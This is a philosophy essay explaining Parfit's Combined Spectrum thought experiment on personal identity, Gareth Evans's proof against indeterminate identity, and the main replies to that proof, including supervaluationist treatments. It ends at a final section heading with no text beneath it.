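# Empty questions and vague identity in Parfit's Combined Spectrum

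## What is the Combined Spectrum, and what does Parfit conclude from it?

The Combined Spectrum is a thought experiment about personal identity from the 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017). Parfit imagines a long range of operations. In the first, surgeons do nothing to him. In each later one, they replace a few more of his cells with cells like those of the film actress Greta Garbo, so that his body, memories and character gradually give way to hers. In the last, nothing of him remains. Parfit asks which of these operations he would survive. He concludes that in the middle of the range the question "Am I about to die?" has no true answer, and that someone who knew everything else about the operation would know all the facts.

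### Identity and vagueness

Philosophers call two white billiard balls that are exactly alike qualitatively identical, though they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still numerically identical with the white ball it was before, because it is the same ball. Survival is a matter of numerical identity. In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit gives the example of marriage, which may make him a qualitatively different person without ending his life.

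On the Reductionist View, which Parfit defends, a person's numerical identity over time just consists in more particular facts. Some are physical, such as the fact that enough of the brain continues to exist as the brain of a living person. Others are psychological, such as remembering an earlier experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping the same beliefs, desires and traits of character from one day to the next. Parfit calls these psychological ties direct connections. Strong connectedness holds when there are at least half as many direct connections over a day as there are in the lives of nearly all actual people, and psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Reductionists disagree about whether the physical or the psychological facts determine identity. Their opponents mostly believe in a further fact beyond both, such as the persistence of a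 soul. They usually think a soul either exists or does not, whereas a person can keep any fraction of their cells and memories.

A vague word has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Heap" is the usual example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no inquiry could establish the minimum number of grains that a heap needs. Vague words give rise to sorites arguments (from the Greek for "heap"). Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, starts from the obvious truth that a million grains, suitably arranged, make a heap. If the word also has no sharp boundary, so that removing one grain never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap, it follows that a single grain is a heap.

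The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes three accounts of where vagueness comes from. On the semantic account, the meaning of the word is open. On the epistemic account, vagueness comes from our limited ability to tell cases apart, and there may be a boundary we cannot find. On the worldly account, the things themselves are vague, not only how we represent them.

### Napoleon and the exact duplicates

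Parfit started from a case that Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, described in 1970. A captor tells his prisoner that he will torture him tomorrow. He then adds that by tomorrow the prisoner will have forgotten the announcement and everything else. The prisoner will also have apparent memories that fit the life of another living man, because the captor will copy them from that man's brain. None of this comforts the prisoner. He still dreads the pain, and the amnesia and madness seem to be additional misfortunes.

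Williams thought the dread rested on the principle that no psychological state excludes future pain, except those, like unconsciousness, that exclude feeling pain at all. He chose pain because torture is nasty whatever one's beliefs or character, whereas a man terrified of heights need not fear finding himself on a mountain top if he will have lost the terror by then. But he also recognized that if the captor moves each man's memories and character into the other's body, it is natural to say that the two have swapped bodies, and that the prisoner should fear for the body he is going to. Williams tentatively concluded that a person stays with the original body, and asked for someone to show him what was wrong with the principle.

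Parfit turned the single case into a range, the Psychological Spectrum. A neurosurgeon has many switches. Each switch he flips removes a few of Parfit's memories, adds a few apparent memories of Napoleon's life, and makes Parfit's character slightly more like Napoleon's. For instance, Parfit becomes more bad-tempered and stops minding the sight of people dying violently. When the surgeon has flipped every switch, the man is psychologically just like Napoleon but still has Parfit's brain. Losing a few memories does not kill anyone, and it is hard to believe that losing a few more would. So the tempting answer is "it is still me throughout". If that is right, the survival of the brain is enough for a person to survive, and psychological continuity is unnecessary.

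In the Physical Spectrum, the mind stays the same and the matter changes. Surgeons replace 1%, 50% or 99% of the cells in Parfit's brain and body with exact duplicates. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build a Replica out of new matter. Everyone who wakes up after these operations has all of Parfit's memories and believes he is Parfit. Replacing 1% would surely not kill him, and if there were a critical percentage above which he would die, nobody could find it by experiment, since every patient would give the same report. Here too, it is tempting to say that the person is Parfit throughout, and Parfit thinks most people find this the least implausible answer. But this time continuity of the mind seems to be enough, even without the original brain.

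One could accept both results and still think that a person survives as long as either physical or psychological continuity remains, so the Combined Spectrum removes the two together.

### From Parfit to Garbo

Parfit supposes that scientists recorded the state of every cell in Garbo's brain and body when she was thirty. In the first case, the surgeons do nothing. In the second, they replace a few of Parfit's cells with dissimilar ones. The man who wakes lacks some of Parfit's memories and has a few apparent memories of Garbo's life. Unlike Parfit, he enjoys acting, and his eyes are a little more like hers. In later cases, the surgeons replace more cells and the changes are greater. Near the far end, a woman wakes who has a few of the original cells, a few apparent memories that fit Parfit's past, and a few of his habits and desires. In every other way she is just like Garbo. In the last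 case, the scientists destroy Parfit's brain and body and then make a perfect Replica of Garbo from new organic matter.

We can number the cases from 0 to 100 by the percentage of cells that the surgeons replace. Case 0 is ordinary life, case 100 is the Replica of Garbo, and the central cases lie around case 50. This is a simplification, because Parfit gives no numbers for this range. His neighbouring cases are also far closer together than cases 50 and 51, which differ by hundreds of billions of cells, and memories need not disappear at the same rate as cells. The argument requires only that physical and psychological connections both fall from complete to none in small steps.

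The Combined Spectrum also requires that a person's mental life depends on the state of the brain. If a soul carried memory and character instead, surgeons who replaced more and more of the brain would find their patient unchanged up to some point and totally transformed after it. Experiments would reveal where that point was. Parfit concedes that the evidence might have turned out this way. But what we know about brains and partial memory loss suggests otherwise, so he takes the operations to be beyond our technical abilities but consistent with the laws of nature.

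Case 100 distinguishes this range from the other two. The man who resembled Napoleon still had Parfit's brain, and the Replica at the end of the Physical Spectrum still had his mind. The woman in case 100 has neither, and no other connection with him. If she were Parfit, he could survive his own cremation if someone made a copy of Garbo afterwards. So "it is still me throughout" is false here. This casts doubt on the small steps by which he seemed to survive as Napoleon, since equally small steps lead to Garbo.

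Parfit argues by elimination. Either he survives in every case, or there is a sharp borderline (a pair of neighbouring cases where he survives in the first but not the second), or in the central cases there is no answer. Case 100, in which he does not survive, rules out the first option. One of the other two must then hold. Let S(n) be the statement "the person who wakes up in case n is Parfit". S(0) is true and S(100) is false. If each statement in between is either true or false, then, counting up from 0, there must be a first false one, S(k). Since S(k − 1) is true, the borderline falls between k − 1 and k. Anyone who rejects the borderline must therefore deny that every S(n) is true or false.

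Parfit gives two reasons for rejecting a sharp line between the cases in which he would survive and those in which he would not. First, the difference between neighbouring cases is trivial. We think of the difference between living and dying as deep, and a few cells and one more psychological change do not seem enough to make that difference. Second, there could never be any evidence of where the line was, even if the operations were performed. Somewhere in the range there would be a first patient who believed that he or she was not Parfit, but that belief would not show where the line was, because people whose memories surgeons have rearranged cannot reliably judge who they are.

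Neither reason proves that there is no line, and Parfit does not claim that it does. He argues that we should accept the Reductionist View because a hidden borderline is harder to believe in. In a 1971 article, he had already admitted that he could not see how to disprove the belief that these questions must have answers, and that describing a problem case could only make the belief seem implausible. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) restated the argument against a critic, Anthony Brueckner, and called a sharp line "incredible" for anyone who does not believe in a further fact.

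The appeal to missing evidence is the weaker of the two reasons, since a line might exist even if we couldn't find it, as some philosophers hold about all vague words. The appeal to triviality is stronger, but it counts against the combination of two beliefs: that any future person must be either Parfit or someone else, and that there is always a deep difference between these outcomes. Reviewing the argument, Parfit notes that the range of cases forces him to abandon at least one of them. Somebody could keep the first belief by dropping the second, and accept a sharp borderline with no deep difference between its two sides. Parfit asks such a person what could make it true that the line falls just there, if we are not souls or anything of the kind.

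We could also draw a line ourselves. Some philosophers think indeterminate identity is incoherent, as Gareth Evans tried to prove, and might recommend that we decide to call the patient Parfit up to case 50 and someone else from case 51. Parfit regards this as a "tidy-minded" version of his own view. Because the line would be arbitrary, it would be irrational to treat case 50 as ordinary survival and case 51 as ordinary death.

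### Empty questions

Parfit calls a question empty when its rival answers describe the same outcome. His simplest example is whether nine grains of sand are a heap. We may not know what to say, but we do not attribute this to ignorance. If we need an answer, we can stipulate that ten grains make a heap and nine do not, but doing so would teach us nothing about the sand.

Political parties are closer to persons, since they have histories. In 1881 the French Socialist Party split into two. Parfit says that, given suitable details about who went where, we could know just what happened without being able to say whether the old party ceased to exist or continued as one of the new ones. Nobody would suggest that it had survived as one of them without our knowing.

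To call the question empty in case 50 is thus to make two claims. The first is that neither "it will be me" nor "it will be someone else" is true. The second is that a person who knows which cells the surgeons will replace, and which memories and traits will go, has nothing left to find out. The first claim could be true without the second. If souls existed but their existence could be vague, it might be neither true nor false that Parfit's soul was still there in case 50, yet someone who knew only about his cells and memories would not know the condition of his soul.

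Parfit sometimes calls a question empty even though he thinks it has a best answer. In another of his imaginary cases, surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body, and two people wake up who both remember his life. Parfit says it is an empty question which of them, if either, he would be, but that the best answer is neither. He later explained that by "best" he did not mean "true". Our concept of a person does not settle the matter, and "neither" is the least arbitrary way to refine that concept. In the central cases of the Combined Spectrum, no answer is best, because any answer would be arbitrary.

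Many questions about identity are not empty, even for a Reductionist. If two clubs with the same name and rules exist at the same time, it is a real question whether you and I belong to the same one. "Will it be me?" also has a true answer in cases 0 and 100.

Parfit thinks that persons are like heaps and parties in the respect that matters, but that we are inclined to believe different things about them. We readily accept borderline cases of heaps and are happy to settle them by decision. But most of us believe that "Am I about to die?" must always have a simple yes or no answer.

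### The person in agony

Suppose that whoever wakes up in case 50 will be in agony. It seems that this person must either be me or not be me, and that I urgently need to know which. Williams made this point in 1970 against anyone who would tell the prisoner in his thought experiment that borderline cases are borderline cases. He thought the remark might satisfy an onlooker but would be no use to the prisoner.

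Our fears can reflect ordinary uncertainty. If I am one of five people and know that one of us will suffer, I am less frightened than if I were sure to be the victim and more frightened than if I were sure to be spared, because I am thinking ahead to the moment when it turns out to be me or someone else. Even when I dread some nameless horror, I know that it will happen to me. In case 50, it is not settled that the pain will be mine, and nothing that happens later will settle it. If I imagine the pain from the inside, I have already taken it to be mine, but if I decide that I cannot, I seem to have taken it to be another person's.

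Mixed feelings don't solve the problem either. I might feel half attached to a keepsake after some puzzling transformation, but the keepsake was never me, and Williams points out that there is no such thing as expecting ambivalent pain. He thinks settling the matter by convention is even worse. Lawyers can decide who owns a piece of property after bewildering changes to it, but no such decision could give me a reason to be afraid, or take one away. Parfit grants that these points have force and adds one of his own. He can imagine being only partly in agony, because he is drifting in and out of consciousness, but he cannot make sense of an agony that someone feels while fully conscious and that is only partly his.

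Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a set of notes for a philosophy course, puts the objection as a short argument. Suppose it could be indeterminate whether I am Q, who sees a white room. Then it would be indeterminate whether I see the white room. But it cannot be indeterminate whether I see a white room, so it cannot be indeterminate whether I am Q. The argument depends on the claim about seeing. If it means that there is always a definite answer to whether someone is having an experience, a Reductionist can agree. In case 50 somebody plainly sees the room or feels the pain, and the only question without an answer is whether this is the person who went in for the operation. If it means that this question must always have an answer too, the argument assumes its conclusion.

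Parfit's reply follows the same line. The patient can know that there will be agony and exactly how the sufferer will be related to him, down to the last cell and memory. If he still didn't know whether the sufferer will be him, there would have to be two possible outcomes, and without a further fact they would not differ in any way. Instead of saying "the person suffering will be me", Parfit would say that there will be suffering related in certain ways to these present experiences. This gives the patient something definite to think, but it does not restore the plain fear or relief that Williams was looking for.

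Parfit suggested in 1971 that the demand for an answer may feel so strong because we project our emotions, so that what we take for bafflement about a further fact is only "the bafflement of our concern". If belief in a further fact is false, this would explain why it persists, but it gives no independent reason to think it false. For that, Parfit relies on the Combined Spectrum and the lack of evidence for souls.

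Parfit does not claim that the argument removes the belief that a future person must either be him or not. He is convinced by the argument at the reflective level, and he is as sure of its conclusion about the central cases as he is of anything in this area. But he expects that at some lower level he will always feel that the belief is true. He compares this to being afraid when he looks out of a window at the top of a skyscraper, even though he knows he is in no danger. When he imagined himself in a central case and reviewed the arguments, they stunned his concern for his own future, but only for a while.

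## Does Evans's proof show that identity cannot be indeterminate?

If the question is empty in case 50, an identity statement can be neither true nor false. Six years before *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Gareth Evans published a one-page argument that seems to rule this out. In *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, Evans (1978) asked more generally whether it is coherent to think that the world itself is vague and contains objects with fuzzy boundaries.

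### The five lines

Let *a* stand for me and *b* for the person who wakes up in case 50. Evans puts the symbol ∇ in front of a statement to mean "it is indeterminate whether". In the notation of *A Note on a Remark of Evans* (Barz 2016), the proof runs as follows.

| Line | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∇(a = b) | It is indeterminate whether I am the person who wakes up. |
| 2 | λx[∇(x = a)]b | The person who wakes up has the property of being indeterminately identical to me. |
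| 3 | ¬∇(a = a) | It is not indeterminate whether I am me. |
| 4 | ¬λx[∇(x = a)]a | I do not have the property of being indeterminately identical to me. |
| 5 | ¬(a = b) | I am not the person who wakes up. |

Line 1 is the assumption that Evans wants to refute. Line 2 restates it by ascribing a property to *b*, the person who wakes up. The expression λx[…] forms that property from the phrase "it is indeterminate whether x is me". Line 3 relies on the fact that everyone is determinately himself or herself, and line 4 restates line 3 in terms of the same property. By Leibniz's Law, if I were the person who wakes up, whatever is true of that person would be true of me. But that person has a property that I lack, so we are two people.

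J. Robert G. Williams (2008), in *Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity*, answers the objection that "being indeterminately identical to me" is only a phrase, not a real property like weighing seventy kilos, by arguing that the proof doesn't need such a property. Line 2 need only mean that the person who wakes up is one of those who are indeterminately identical to me, and line 4 that I am not one of them. The same person cannot be both among them and not among them.

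Nathan Salmon found a similar proof independently in 1977, while writing his doctoral dissertation, and published it in 1981. *Identity Facts* (Salmon 2002) states it in terms of pairs. Suppose there is no fact about whether x is y. There is a fact about whether x is x, so the pair ⟨x, y⟩ differs from the pair ⟨x, x⟩. The pairs can differ only if y differs from x. But then there is a fact about whether x is y, which contradicts the supposition.

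### From "not me" to a contradiction

Evans writes that line 5 contradicts his initial assumption, line 1. But line 5 is the claim that I am not the person who wakes up, whereas the denial of line 1 would be that it is determinate whether I am. Barz points out that the two lines are not exact opposites, since both would be false if I were definitely that person. This alone would not defeat the proof, because Evans only needs to derive something that cannot be true together with line 1. However, an opponent may accept both lines, holding that I am not that person and that it is indeterminate whether I am. Priest (2021), in *Evans' Argument and Vague Objects*, observes that Evans can exclude this only with the principle that distinct things are always determinately distinct.

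He cannot derive it from a general principle that if something is so, it is determinate whether it is so. Heck (1998), in *That There Might Be Vague Objects (So Far as Concerns Logic)*, shows that such a principle would rule out all vagueness, including vagueness about heaps. In standard logic, either A or not-A. If A, the principle makes it determinate whether A. If not-A, the principle makes it determinate whether not-A, and therefore whether A. The argument would then not need to mention identity.

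Evans's closing remark is meant to supply the contradiction. It relies on S5, a system of modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility). In S5, whatever is possible is necessarily possible, and whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. Evans suggests that if "definitely" (Δ) and "indefinitely" (∇) behave as necessity and possibility do in S5, we can put "definitely" in front of lines 1 to 4 and of Leibniz's Law. We then reach Δ¬(a = b), "definitely, I am not the person who wakes up", which does contradict line 1.

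The remark contains a slip. Evans calls the two operators duals, like necessity and possibility, where something is possible when its opposite is not necessary. Barz points out that if ∇ is the dual of Δ, then line 3 is equivalent to "definitely, I am not me", which implies that I am not me. Heck passes on a report, which goes back to the American philosopher David Lewis, that Evans retracted the slip in correspondence.

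The argument is easy to repair. Indeterminacy is more like contingency than possibility, since it is indeterminate whether p when it is neither definitely the case that p nor definitely the case that not-p. Priest uses this definition to reconstruct the argument. Lines 1 to 5 show that if it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*, then *a* is not *b*. This conditional follows from logic alone, so it holds definitely. In S5, whatever is indeterminate is definitely indeterminate. Hence, if it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*, then *a* is definitely not *b*, and so it is not indeterminate whether *a* is *b*.

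Priest objects that S5 rules out higher-order vagueness. In the Combined Spectrum, it would imply a sharp line between the cases in which I definitely survive and all the others. Heck adds that in such a logic, putting "definitely" in front of any statement would remove all its vagueness, and that nobody who believes in vagueness in the world has to accept this.

However, rejecting S5 is of limited help with case 50. The reconstruction requires only that the case being considered is definitely indeterminate, not that every indeterminate case is. Robert Williams thinks that if it is ever indeterminate whether someone survives a trauma that destroys his character, some of these cases will be clearly indeterminate. Case 50 is about as far as possible from both ends of the range. Higher-order vagueness may block the argument for cases near the edge of the central region, but not for those in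 the middle.

Barz avoids S5 and instead strengthens Leibniz's Law to say that if x has a property that y lacks, then x and y are determinately distinct. A contradiction with line 1 then follows by elementary steps. Barz argues that objecting that two things could differ without differing determinately presupposes indeterminate identity, and so begs the question against Evans. But being identical to x is a property that x has and everything distinct from x lacks. The strengthened law therefore implies the missing principle, that distinct things are always determinately distinct, so an opponent can make the same charge against Barz.

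Parfit cannot accept line 5, even without a formal contradiction. Robert Williams remarks that if every supposed case of indeterminate identity turns out to be a case of distinctness, "the game is up anyway". I would survive only in the cases where I determinately survive. In every central case, somebody else would wake up, and the answer to "Am I about to die?" would be yes. Parfit therefore has to show that the proof goes wrong before line 5.

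### Broome's answer

Parfit says very little about the proof. In *How We Are Not What We Believe*, the chapter of *Reasons and Persons* that contains the Combined Spectrum, he mentions the charge that indeterminate identity is incoherent and says he believes that it "has been answered". In his notes he cites Evans and Salmon for the charge and John Broome's article "Indefiniteness in Identity" (1984) for the answer. Robert Williams sets Broome's defence aside because he counts it among those that give up classical logic, the standard logic in which every statement is either true or false.

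Priest shows how a defence of this general kind can work. Suppose that "a = b" can be true, false or neither. If "a = b" is true, Leibniz's Law still guarantees that whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. But Evans reasons in the other direction, from a difference in properties to distinctness. If *b* has a property that *a* lacks, it follows only that "a = b" is not true, and it may be neither true nor false. Johnsen (1989), in *Is Vague Identity Incoherent?*, similarly objects that Salmon's proof relies on a stronger version of Leibniz's Law than classical logic guarantees.

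This suits Parfit, who holds that in the central cases "it will be me" is neither true nor false. But it has a consequence that is hard to accept. Lines 2 and 4 would both be true, so the person who wakes up would have a property that I lack, yet it would not be false that we are the same person. Heck can understand how, when identity is indeterminate, it could also be indeterminate whether two things share all their properties. But he does not see how one could admit a plain difference between them and still not call them distinct. Robert Williams thinks the backward version of the law is no more open to rejection than the law itself. He also doubts that logics with extra truth values help with vagueness in general, since they make some contradictions less than completely false.

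### Imprecise names

Lewis thought that many readers had missed Evans's point. On his reading, Evans accepted that some identity statements are vague and wanted to show that the vagueness comes from our words. According to a University of Manchester account of Lewis's letters, he began writing to other philosophers about the proof soon after it appeared, and a letter of November 1978 led to his article "Vague Identity: Evans Misunderstood" (1988).

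Robert Williams draws on Lewis to explain why the proof fails for imprecise names. It is contingent whether the number of planets is eight, but it does not follow that some number is contingently identical to eight, because eight could not have been any other number. The phrase "the number of planets" picks out different numbers in different possible situations, so the statement that it is contingently eight does not ascribe a property to any one number. Similarly, our use of "Kilimanjaro" does not settle which of many slightly different masses of rock it names. If K1 is one of them, it is indeterminate whether Kilimanjaro is K1, but no mass of rock is indeterminately identical to K1. When *b* is imprecise in this way, line 1 can be true and line 2 false.

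Scholars still dispute what Evans meant his proof to do. *Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity* (2003) describes two incompatible readings. On one, he deliberately built an invalid argument to show that believers in vague objects cannot say where it goes wrong. On the other, he offered a valid argument against identity statements whose vagueness comes from the world. Either way, the proof does not threaten Parfit if he says that the words "the person who wakes up in case 50" do not settle which of several candidates they refer to.

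Salmon is stricter, holding that an identity statement always has a truth value if both names in it really refer to something. Suppose I give the name "Mary" to the most beautiful woman in the room, but no one woman is determinately the most beautiful. On his view, I have failed to name anybody, rather than named somebody vaguely. This view is hard to apply to case 50, where someone plainly wakes up and we can point to that person.

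### Vagueness in the world

Some philosophers place the indeterminacy in objects themselves rather than in language. Priest starts from things like Mount Everest, which has no precise boundary, and concludes that something must be wrong with Evans's proof. In his model, a vague object has several precise versions, much as one could draw Everest's boundary along many different lines. Two vague objects may coincide when made precise in one way and differ when made precise in another, so it is indeterminate whether *a* is *b*. Leibniz's Law also fails for statements that contain "definitely". When the objects are made precise in the first way, *a* is *b* and *a* is definitely *a*, but *a* is not definitely *b*. Priest insists that this differs from Lewis's diagnosis, because in his own model each name always refers to the same vague object.

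But the indeterminacy here is about whether two objects share a precise version. Priest also defines a stricter relation, that of being the very same vague object, which obeys Leibniz's Law without exception and is always determinate. A patient who asks "Will that be me?" seems to want to know about the stricter relation, and that question always has an answer in Priest's model. Parfit needs the identity to be indeterminate, but Priest is defending vague objects, and he points out that these need not give rise to indeterminate identities.

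Heck also separates the two, though he accepts more of the proof. He allows us to infer "definitely A" from A if we have asserted A, but not if we are only supposing it for the sake of argument. Someone who asserts line 1 can then infer "definitely, I am not that person" from line 5, and so contradicts himself. But because the rule does not apply to suppositions, we cannot turn this into a proof that every identity is determinate. A believer in vague objects may therefore decline to say that every identity statement is true or false, as long as he never says that a particular one is neither. Heck compares this with intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics that ties truth to proof. Intuitionists do not accept that every mathematical statement is true or false, but they do not believe that any are neither.

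If Parfit adopted Heck's position, he could decline to accept a sharp borderline, but he could no longer say that neither answer is true in case 50.

Robert Williams tries to combine indeterminacy that comes from the world with classical logic, Leibniz's Law in both directions and even S5. He agrees that only an imprecise name can block the proof, but he thinks a name can be imprecise because the world is unsettled, even when we have done everything we can to fix what the name refers to. Suppose two possible worlds, each perfectly precise, represent reality equally well. In one, a man survives a great psychological change and grows old. In the other, the change destroys him and a new individual takes his place. When we point to the old man in the dock and say "that man", it is indeterminate whether we mean the original man or the new individual.

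If we treat case 50 the same way, "the person who wakes up" refers to me in one of these worlds and to a newcomer in the other. Line 1 is then true, but line 2 is false, because I am determinately myself and the newcomer is determinately someone else, so nobody is indeterminately identical to me.

Robert Williams admits that he is not defending vague instances of the identity relation, only identity statements that are vague because reality is vague. Parfit faces a more serious difficulty, because the two worlds would contain the same cells, memories and traits of character, and would differ only in whether I am the person who wakes up. A Reductionist does not think this is a difference in what happens. So Williams's defence may preserve the claim that neither answer is true but lose the claim that nothing is left to find out, much as a vague soul would.

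Reading "Am I about to die?" as "Will I exist tomorrow?", a question about existence rather than identity, would not avoid Evans's proof. Robert Williams adapts an argument by Katherine Hawley to show this. Applied to case 50, the argument uses two sets, the set of everyone alive after the operation and the set of everyone alive then except me. Sets are identical when they have the same members, so these two are identical if and only if I am dead. If it is indeterminate whether I exist, it is also indeterminate whether the sets are identical. Evans's proof then applies to the sets, and so does the reply that one of the names is imprecise.

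### Fission and Fine's four points

In the case philosophers call fission, the two halves of Parfit's brain are transplanted into different bodies. A tempting view is that he survives, but that it is indeterminate which of the two resulting people he is. Robert Williams treats this case the same way as that of the man in the dock. If an amoeba called Sue divides into Sally and Sandy, "Sandy" refers to Sue in one of the worlds that represent reality and to a new amoeba in another.

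Kit Fine, by contrast, holds that indeterminacy belongs to a range of cases and never to a single one. In his logic, one cannot consistently deny that a given statement is either true or false, but one can consistently deny that two or more statements are all either true or false. He calls the person before fission Primo and the people afterwards Lefty and Righty. His model has four points, arranged as a diamond. At the top, Primo is both Lefty and Righty. At the left corner he is only Lefty, at the right corner he is only Righty, and at the bottom neither identity is true. Any two points are compatible unless they are opposite corners. A statement's negation is true at a point only if the statement is true at no compatible point. At the bottom, "Primo is Lefty" is not true, but its negation isn't true either, because the statement is true at the left corner, which is compatible with the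 bottom.

Fine leaves "definitely" out of his language, so line 1 of Evans's proof cannot be stated in it and the proof cannot start. In the Combined Spectrum, a logic like this would let Parfit deny that every statement from S(0) to S(100) is true or false without asserting line 1 about any particular case.

Timothy Williamson, who believes that vague words have sharp boundaries, objects that we can reintroduce "definitely" using only what Fine already uses to explain negation. A statement is definitely true at a point if it is true at every point compatible with that one. At the left corner, Primo is Lefty, and Primo is definitely Primo. By Leibniz's Law, Primo should be definitely Lefty there. But then "Primo is Lefty" would have to be true at the bottom as well, and it is not. Fine cannot readily blame an imprecise name, since he treats the puzzle as one of logic and metaphysics, not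 language. He must say that the definition does not give "definitely" a genuine meaning. This reply is consistent but uncomfortable, because his own model seems to supply the definition.

### Parfit's fallback

Parfit does not rely entirely on Broome. If Evans is right, Parfit can still draw an arbitrary line that extends our criterion of identity to the cases it does not cover. In *How We Are Not What We Believe*, he distinguishes this from the view that the true criterion already draws a line that we cannot know. If we chose the line ourselves, it would still be true that identity is not what matters, which Parfit calls the most important claim in the Reductionist View.

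Parfit has a separate argument for that claim. If surgeons transplanted half of his brain and destroyed the other half, Parfit argues, the resulting person would be him. In fission, surgeons transplant both halves into different bodies, and he has the same intrinsic relation to each of the two resulting people. He cannot be identical to both. He concludes that this relation contains what matters even when it is not identity. This argument does not require any identity statement to be neither true nor false, so Evans's proof does not affect it.

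The fallback gives less support to the claim that the question is empty. We can extend a criterion only to cases that it leaves open. If the proof showed that every identity statement is already true or false, no case would be open. We could give the words "same person" a new meaning, but the old meaning would still have a sharp borderline, which Parfit finds incredible. If the proof excludes only indeterminacy in the world, as Lewis held, our words may leave case 50 open and we are free to settle it. But then "it will be me" can be indeterminate, and Parfit does not need the fallback.

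## Is it only our concept of a person that leaves the question open?

Evans's proof is compatible with the view that the indeterminacy comes from our words. On this semantic reading, our use of the words "same person" does not determine whether they apply in case 50, though the facts of the case are complete and definite. The surgeons replace particular cells, particular memories disappear, and someone with a particular body and character wakes up.

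Parfit thought that only our concept of a person leaves the question open. He told Brueckner that this concept does not settle the matter in fission, and the same point applies to his ranges of operations. In *The unimportance of identity*, he explains that the question has no answer because "we have not yet decided which description to apply".

Parfit illustrates this with a Channel crossing. He knows he will feel sea-sick, as he always does, and wonders whether that sensation counts as pain. Since he already knows what the crossing will feel like, he is asking only about the word "pain". If he instead asks a doctor whether some treatment will hurt, he is asking what will happen. Parfit thinks a patient who knows everything else about the operation and still asks "Will it be me?" is in the same position as the passenger.

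Parfit admits that knowing the details of a single case is not always enough. If we saw something strange happen to an unknown animal, we might have to learn how its species develops before we could say whether it had survived or produced a new animal. But the Combined Spectrum consists of artificial operations, and we could not learn how to describe them from any discovery about natural human development.

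### True answers and best descriptions

In *Parfit on what matters in survival*, Brueckner (1993) examined the role of indeterminate identity in Parfit's reasoning. He was puzzled by the idea that an empty question could have a best answer. He objected that if all the possible answers are neither true nor false, one may be more comforting or convenient than another, but none can fit the facts better. In his view, either the question has no answer, and it is misguided to refine our concept to produce one, or one of the answers is determinately true.

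Parfit agrees that "best" does not mean "true" here. He does not call the best refinement of our concept true because we have not already refined our concept in this way, and because most of us still half believe in a deep further fact, so calling "neither of them will be me" true would suggest that this fact was absent. Calling it true while still arguing that identity is not what matters would also beg the question, because "neither" is the best description of fission only if identity is not what matters. If identity is what matters, "neither" wrongly implies that dividing is as bad as dying.

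Brueckner's complaint is weaker in case 50, where Parfit does not think any answer is best. He also accepts that in most problem cases we should leave the question unanswered, since an answer is unnecessary and may make us forget that the question was empty.

### Twenty-one sharpenings

Supervaluationism is a theory of vague words that makes the semantic reading precise. It uses all the sharpenings of a word, which are the admissible ways of making it exact. Suppose each sharpening of "is me" fixes a last case in which I survive, and this can be any case from 40 to 60, so that there are 21 sharpenings.

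| Case | Sharpenings on which the person who wakes up is me | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 21 of 21 | Determinately me |
| 41 | 20 of 21 | Indeterminate |
| 50 | 11 of 21 | Indeterminate |
| 60 | 1 of 21 | Indeterminate |
| 61 to 100 | 0 of 21 | Determinately not me |

On the standard version of the theory, a statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither if it is true on some and false on others. So "it will be me" is neither true nor false in case 50, as Parfit holds.

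The statement "there is a last case in which I survive" is true on all 21 sharpenings, since each has a last case, and it is therefore true. But "case 47 is the last case in which I survive" is true on only one sharpening, and the same goes for every other case from 40 to 60, so no particular case is determinately the last.

Similarly, "Either it will be me or it won't" is true in case 50, although neither half of it is true. Gustafsson (2017), in *The unimportance of being any future person*, notes that supervaluationism allows "A or B" to be true when A and B are both indeterminate. This may help to explain why the belief that a future person must be me or not me is so hard to give up. On this theory the belief is correct, but it is a mistake to infer from it that one of the two alternatives is true.

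Whether this conflicts with Parfit's rejection of a sharp borderline depends on what he means by one. In his reply to Brueckner, he describes it as a line up to which it is determinate that the person would be me, while in the very next case it is determinate that he would not. The table has no such line, because 20 indeterminate cases separate case 40 from case 61. (Brueckner objects that there are now two sharp lines, at the edges of the indeterminate region.) There is also no hidden fact about where I die, since the 21 lines are only places where we might choose to draw a borderline.

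The example therefore does not contain the kind of borderline that Parfit calls incredible. However, if Parfit accepted supervaluationism, he could no longer say that there is no last case in which he survives, only that no case is determinately the last. Anyone who thinks that a last case must be some particular case will find this evasive, and will need a different theory of vague words to support the semantic reading.

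### Body, mind and the meaning of "person"

Sider (2001), in *Criteria of personal identity and the limits of conceptual analysis*, also attributes an unanswerable question about identity to our words. He concludes that nothing settles whether a person goes where the body goes or where the mind goes, because "person" has a candidate meaning for each view. Sider assumes that a word has whichever meaning best combines fitting the way we use the word with matching a real division in nature. People who cannot tell gold from fool's gold may call both "gold", but they still mean gold, because it is a natural kind that fits most of what they say.

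Sider holds that neither candidate for "person" stands out like this. We say both that Grandpa is gone and that he is there in the casket. Our reactions to Bernard Williams's story of the prisoner are just as divided. Neither bodily nor psychological continuity is a basic kind in physics, and neither seems to have a simpler physical basis than the other.

Sider's two candidates give different answers about the man with Parfit's brain and Napoleon's mind. They do not differ in this way about case 50, because physical and psychological continuity fade together in the Combined Spectrum. If we decided that persons follow their bodies, we would still have to ask whether half the cells are enough. If we decided that they follow their minds, we would have to ask the same about half the memories and traits. Sider says the indeterminacy he describes is "not exactly vagueness", but his method can be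 extended to the Combined Spectrum. A meaning that puts the last case of survival at 47 does not seem to fit our use of "person" any better than one that puts it at 48, and it is no more natural.

The method works only if the candidates exist. Many philosophers, including Lewis, think that persons are spread out in time as well as space, and that almost any collection of momentary stages makes up an object. If so, there are many candidates, some of which end sooner than others. But if persons have no such temporal parts, and two things can never occupy the same place at once, then "person" can apply to only one thing in my chair, and we can ask how much change it would survive. Sider thinks this question may well have a determinate answer. The semantic reading therefore needs a theory of how things persist, which Parfit's remarks about concepts do not supply.

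### One name, many candidates

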